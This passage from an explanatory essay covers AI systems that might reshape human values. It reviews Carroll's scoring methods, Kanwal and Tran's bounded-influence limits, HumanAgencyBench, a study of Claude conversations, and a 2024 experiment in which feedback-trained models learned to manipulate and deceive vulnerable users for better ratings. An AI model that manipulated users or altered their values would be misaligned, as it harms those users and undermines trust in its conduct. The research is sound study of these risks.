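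Planning only for the present wouldn't reliably solve this. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts people now but makes them trust a website less later. A system that ignores later effects keeps serving clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may learn to stop.

Final scoring is even more permissive. Suppose altering the woman took nine miserable years but left her so fond of idleness that she looked back on all ten with approval. Final scoring would leave out the misery that real-time scoring counts, and would be based on approval that the change itself had produced.

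Initial scoring protects her in this example, but it can trap people. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his values, the AI would keep him one, and would try to convert him back if he lost interest. Initial scoring can also cause changes that the person would not welcome afterwards. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there.

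The remaining methods avoid some of these problems by giving up some of the benefits. Under natural shifts, a person's values can develop, but an AI gets no credit for helping her develop better ones. Constrained real-time scoring might rule out even helping with the project, if success would make her more ambitious than she would otherwise have been. Privileged scoring could use her extrapolated volition, but someone has to decide how to extrapolate it.

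A stranger weakness of unambiguous desirability is that it could stop the AI from helping the woman because of an objection from a version of her who would exist only if the AI had altered her. Suppose that this version loved idleness and would give the project only 1 point a year with the AI's help, because the help led to more work. That is less than the 2 points for being left alone, so the AI could no longer help.

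Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight methods either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical, even assuming that the AI knows exactly how a person would judge everything in every cognitive state. More information about the person's preferences would therefore not solve the problem.

Her opinion of the change might help, though. Suppose we keep every number in the example but relabel the woman's present values as an addict's and her new values as those of someone who has recovered. Most people would now want the AI to change her. The woman could explain the difference, even though the scores are the same. An addict may say that she longs to be free of her craving, whereas a woman absorbed in a project may say that she would hate to stop caring about it. Humans, unlike hens, can express preferences about moving from one set of values to another, but Carroll and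 colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent them.

### Limits on influence

Some researchers would rather restrict how an AI may influence people than find the right total for it to maximise. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a ranking of preferences leaves out much of what people mean by their values. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. We already expect something similar of doctors, who may not do whatever would most satisfy a patient. A standard for AI assistants could forbid changing a user's values in ways she hadn't asked for.

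This seems a good approach for systems that people can supervise and replace. It helps less with a superintelligence. A doctor who ignores the standards can lose her licence, but people might have no comparable power over the AI. The AI could also influence the negotiations.

Kanwal and Tran propose more specific limits. Their central one, bounded influence, compares a person's expected preferences with those she would have under some baseline, such as minimal interference by the AI. At each time *t*:

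influence(*t*) = distance between her expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under the baseline

The AI must keep this distance below a maximum at all times and keep the sum of the distances over the whole period within a budget.

Suppose a woman's ambition would stay at 100 under the baseline, and the maximum distance is 12 points. An AI that lowered her ambition by 5 points a year would have to stop after two years, because a third step would put her 15 points away. This limit would block the gradual changes that worried Soares, but it would also stop a teacher from gradually giving a bored student a passion for physics, unless the baseline already included good teaching. For this reason, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose preferences are developing under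 the influence of addiction or discrimination.

Another weakness of the formula is that it compares averages. Suppose an AI tossed a coin and moved the woman's ambition from 100 to either 50 or 150. Her expected ambition would still be 100, so the measured influence would be zero, even though the AI was certain to change her drastically. A better rule would limit the change in each possible outcome.

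Kanwal and Tran add four other requirements, but none of them clearly rules out redesign:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values. A woman who wanted nothing except idleness would have very little conflict.
- Reflective endorsement requires her to approve of what happened when she looks back with her final values. An AI could satisfy it by altering those values.
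- Epistemic integrity forbids an AI to increase the factual errors that shape her preferences. An AI that edited her brain wouldn't need to tell her anything false.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the AI to keep her options open when it isn't sure what she wants. A very confident AI would have little reason to hold back.

Preventing redesign therefore relies mainly on bounded influence, whose effect depends on the baseline, how distance is measured and the size of the budget. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open and present the framework as a starting point. Even perfect limits would protect people only if an AI accepted them.

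### How chatbots respond to what users say

Existing chatbots provide some evidence about whether AI systems respect the values people state. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour they thought would support users' agency. They used one model to write thousands of imaginary user messages, selected 500 for each behaviour, and had another model grade the replies.

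Of the six behaviours tested, value manipulation is closest to redesign. Each imaginary user stated an odd value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and described a decision in which following it would mean giving up a conventional benefit, such as money. A model scored well if it accepted the value and helped the user act on it, and badly if it steered the user towards the conventional benefit. The average score was 42.1%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on this behaviour, averaging 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's.

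Low scores here don't necessarily show disrespect. If a friend turned down a good job because its title wasn't a palindrome, many people would question the decision, some of them rightly. Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values partly to keep the models' moral training and safety filters from affecting the results, so the scores may not predict how a model would treat someone's religion or life's work. Each test also involved only one message and one reply.

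The grading is imperfect too. In a check with 468 people, the grading model's scores agreed moderately with the average human score, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people agreed less with the average of the others, at 0.32. This suggests that the grader was reasonably good, but that people don't agree on what it means to support someone's agency.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, but its results still show that greater capability didn't reliably bring more support for agency. Several of the newest models it tested scored between 62% and 81% on asking users to clarify what they wanted, while 12 of the older ones scored below 10%. But on discouraging users from treating a chatbot as a partner or close friend, scores for Anthropic's models fell from around 90% to between 12% and 24% in a single generation.

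Evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret but closer to everyday life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. An AI model classified the conversations so the researchers didn't have to read them.

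Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Although humans can say what they value, users often invited Claude's influence by asking it to do this for them. They wanted Claude to judge whether a partner was manipulative, decide whether they should leave, or write a message ending the relationship. Some sent Claude's words unchanged and regretted it, and one summary of such cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

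Their ratings were also a poor guide to whether the conversations had served them well. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have acted on false beliefs. Ratings were lower when users had taken actions that didn't fit their values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it.

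Developers use judgments like these to train preference models, which score possible replies during a chatbot's training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment. They generated up to 32 replies to each and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The frequency of such replies changed little, even though developers had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

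The study has important limits. It mostly measured the potential for harm, and the researchers couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next. A person who lets Claude write a difficult message may have thought carefully about what she wants to say. The researchers found no confirmed case of someone adopting a value judgment that wasn't her own, but people might not notice such a change or mention it to the chatbot.

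*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that trained language models on feedback from simulated users, directly rewarding the users' approval. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to tell them apart and exploit them for better ratings, while behaving properly with the others.

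None of these systems could rewrite anyone's brain, and their users could stop talking to them at any time. A superintelligence might also develop its goals very differently. The results are therefore weak evidence about how likely a superintelligence is to redesign people, but they do count against the hope that an AI will respect people's values simply because it can understand what they say. The models in the 2024 experiment picked up enough about their users to exploit them, and more understanding might have made the models better at exploiting them.

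Encouragingly, some models did very well on particular tests, so developers can train an AI to behave as though a user's own judgment matters. They could also ask people for feedback months later, when regret has had time to appear, and give less weight to same-day ratings. It would be harder to find out whether a model trained this way cared about people's answers or only about its scores.
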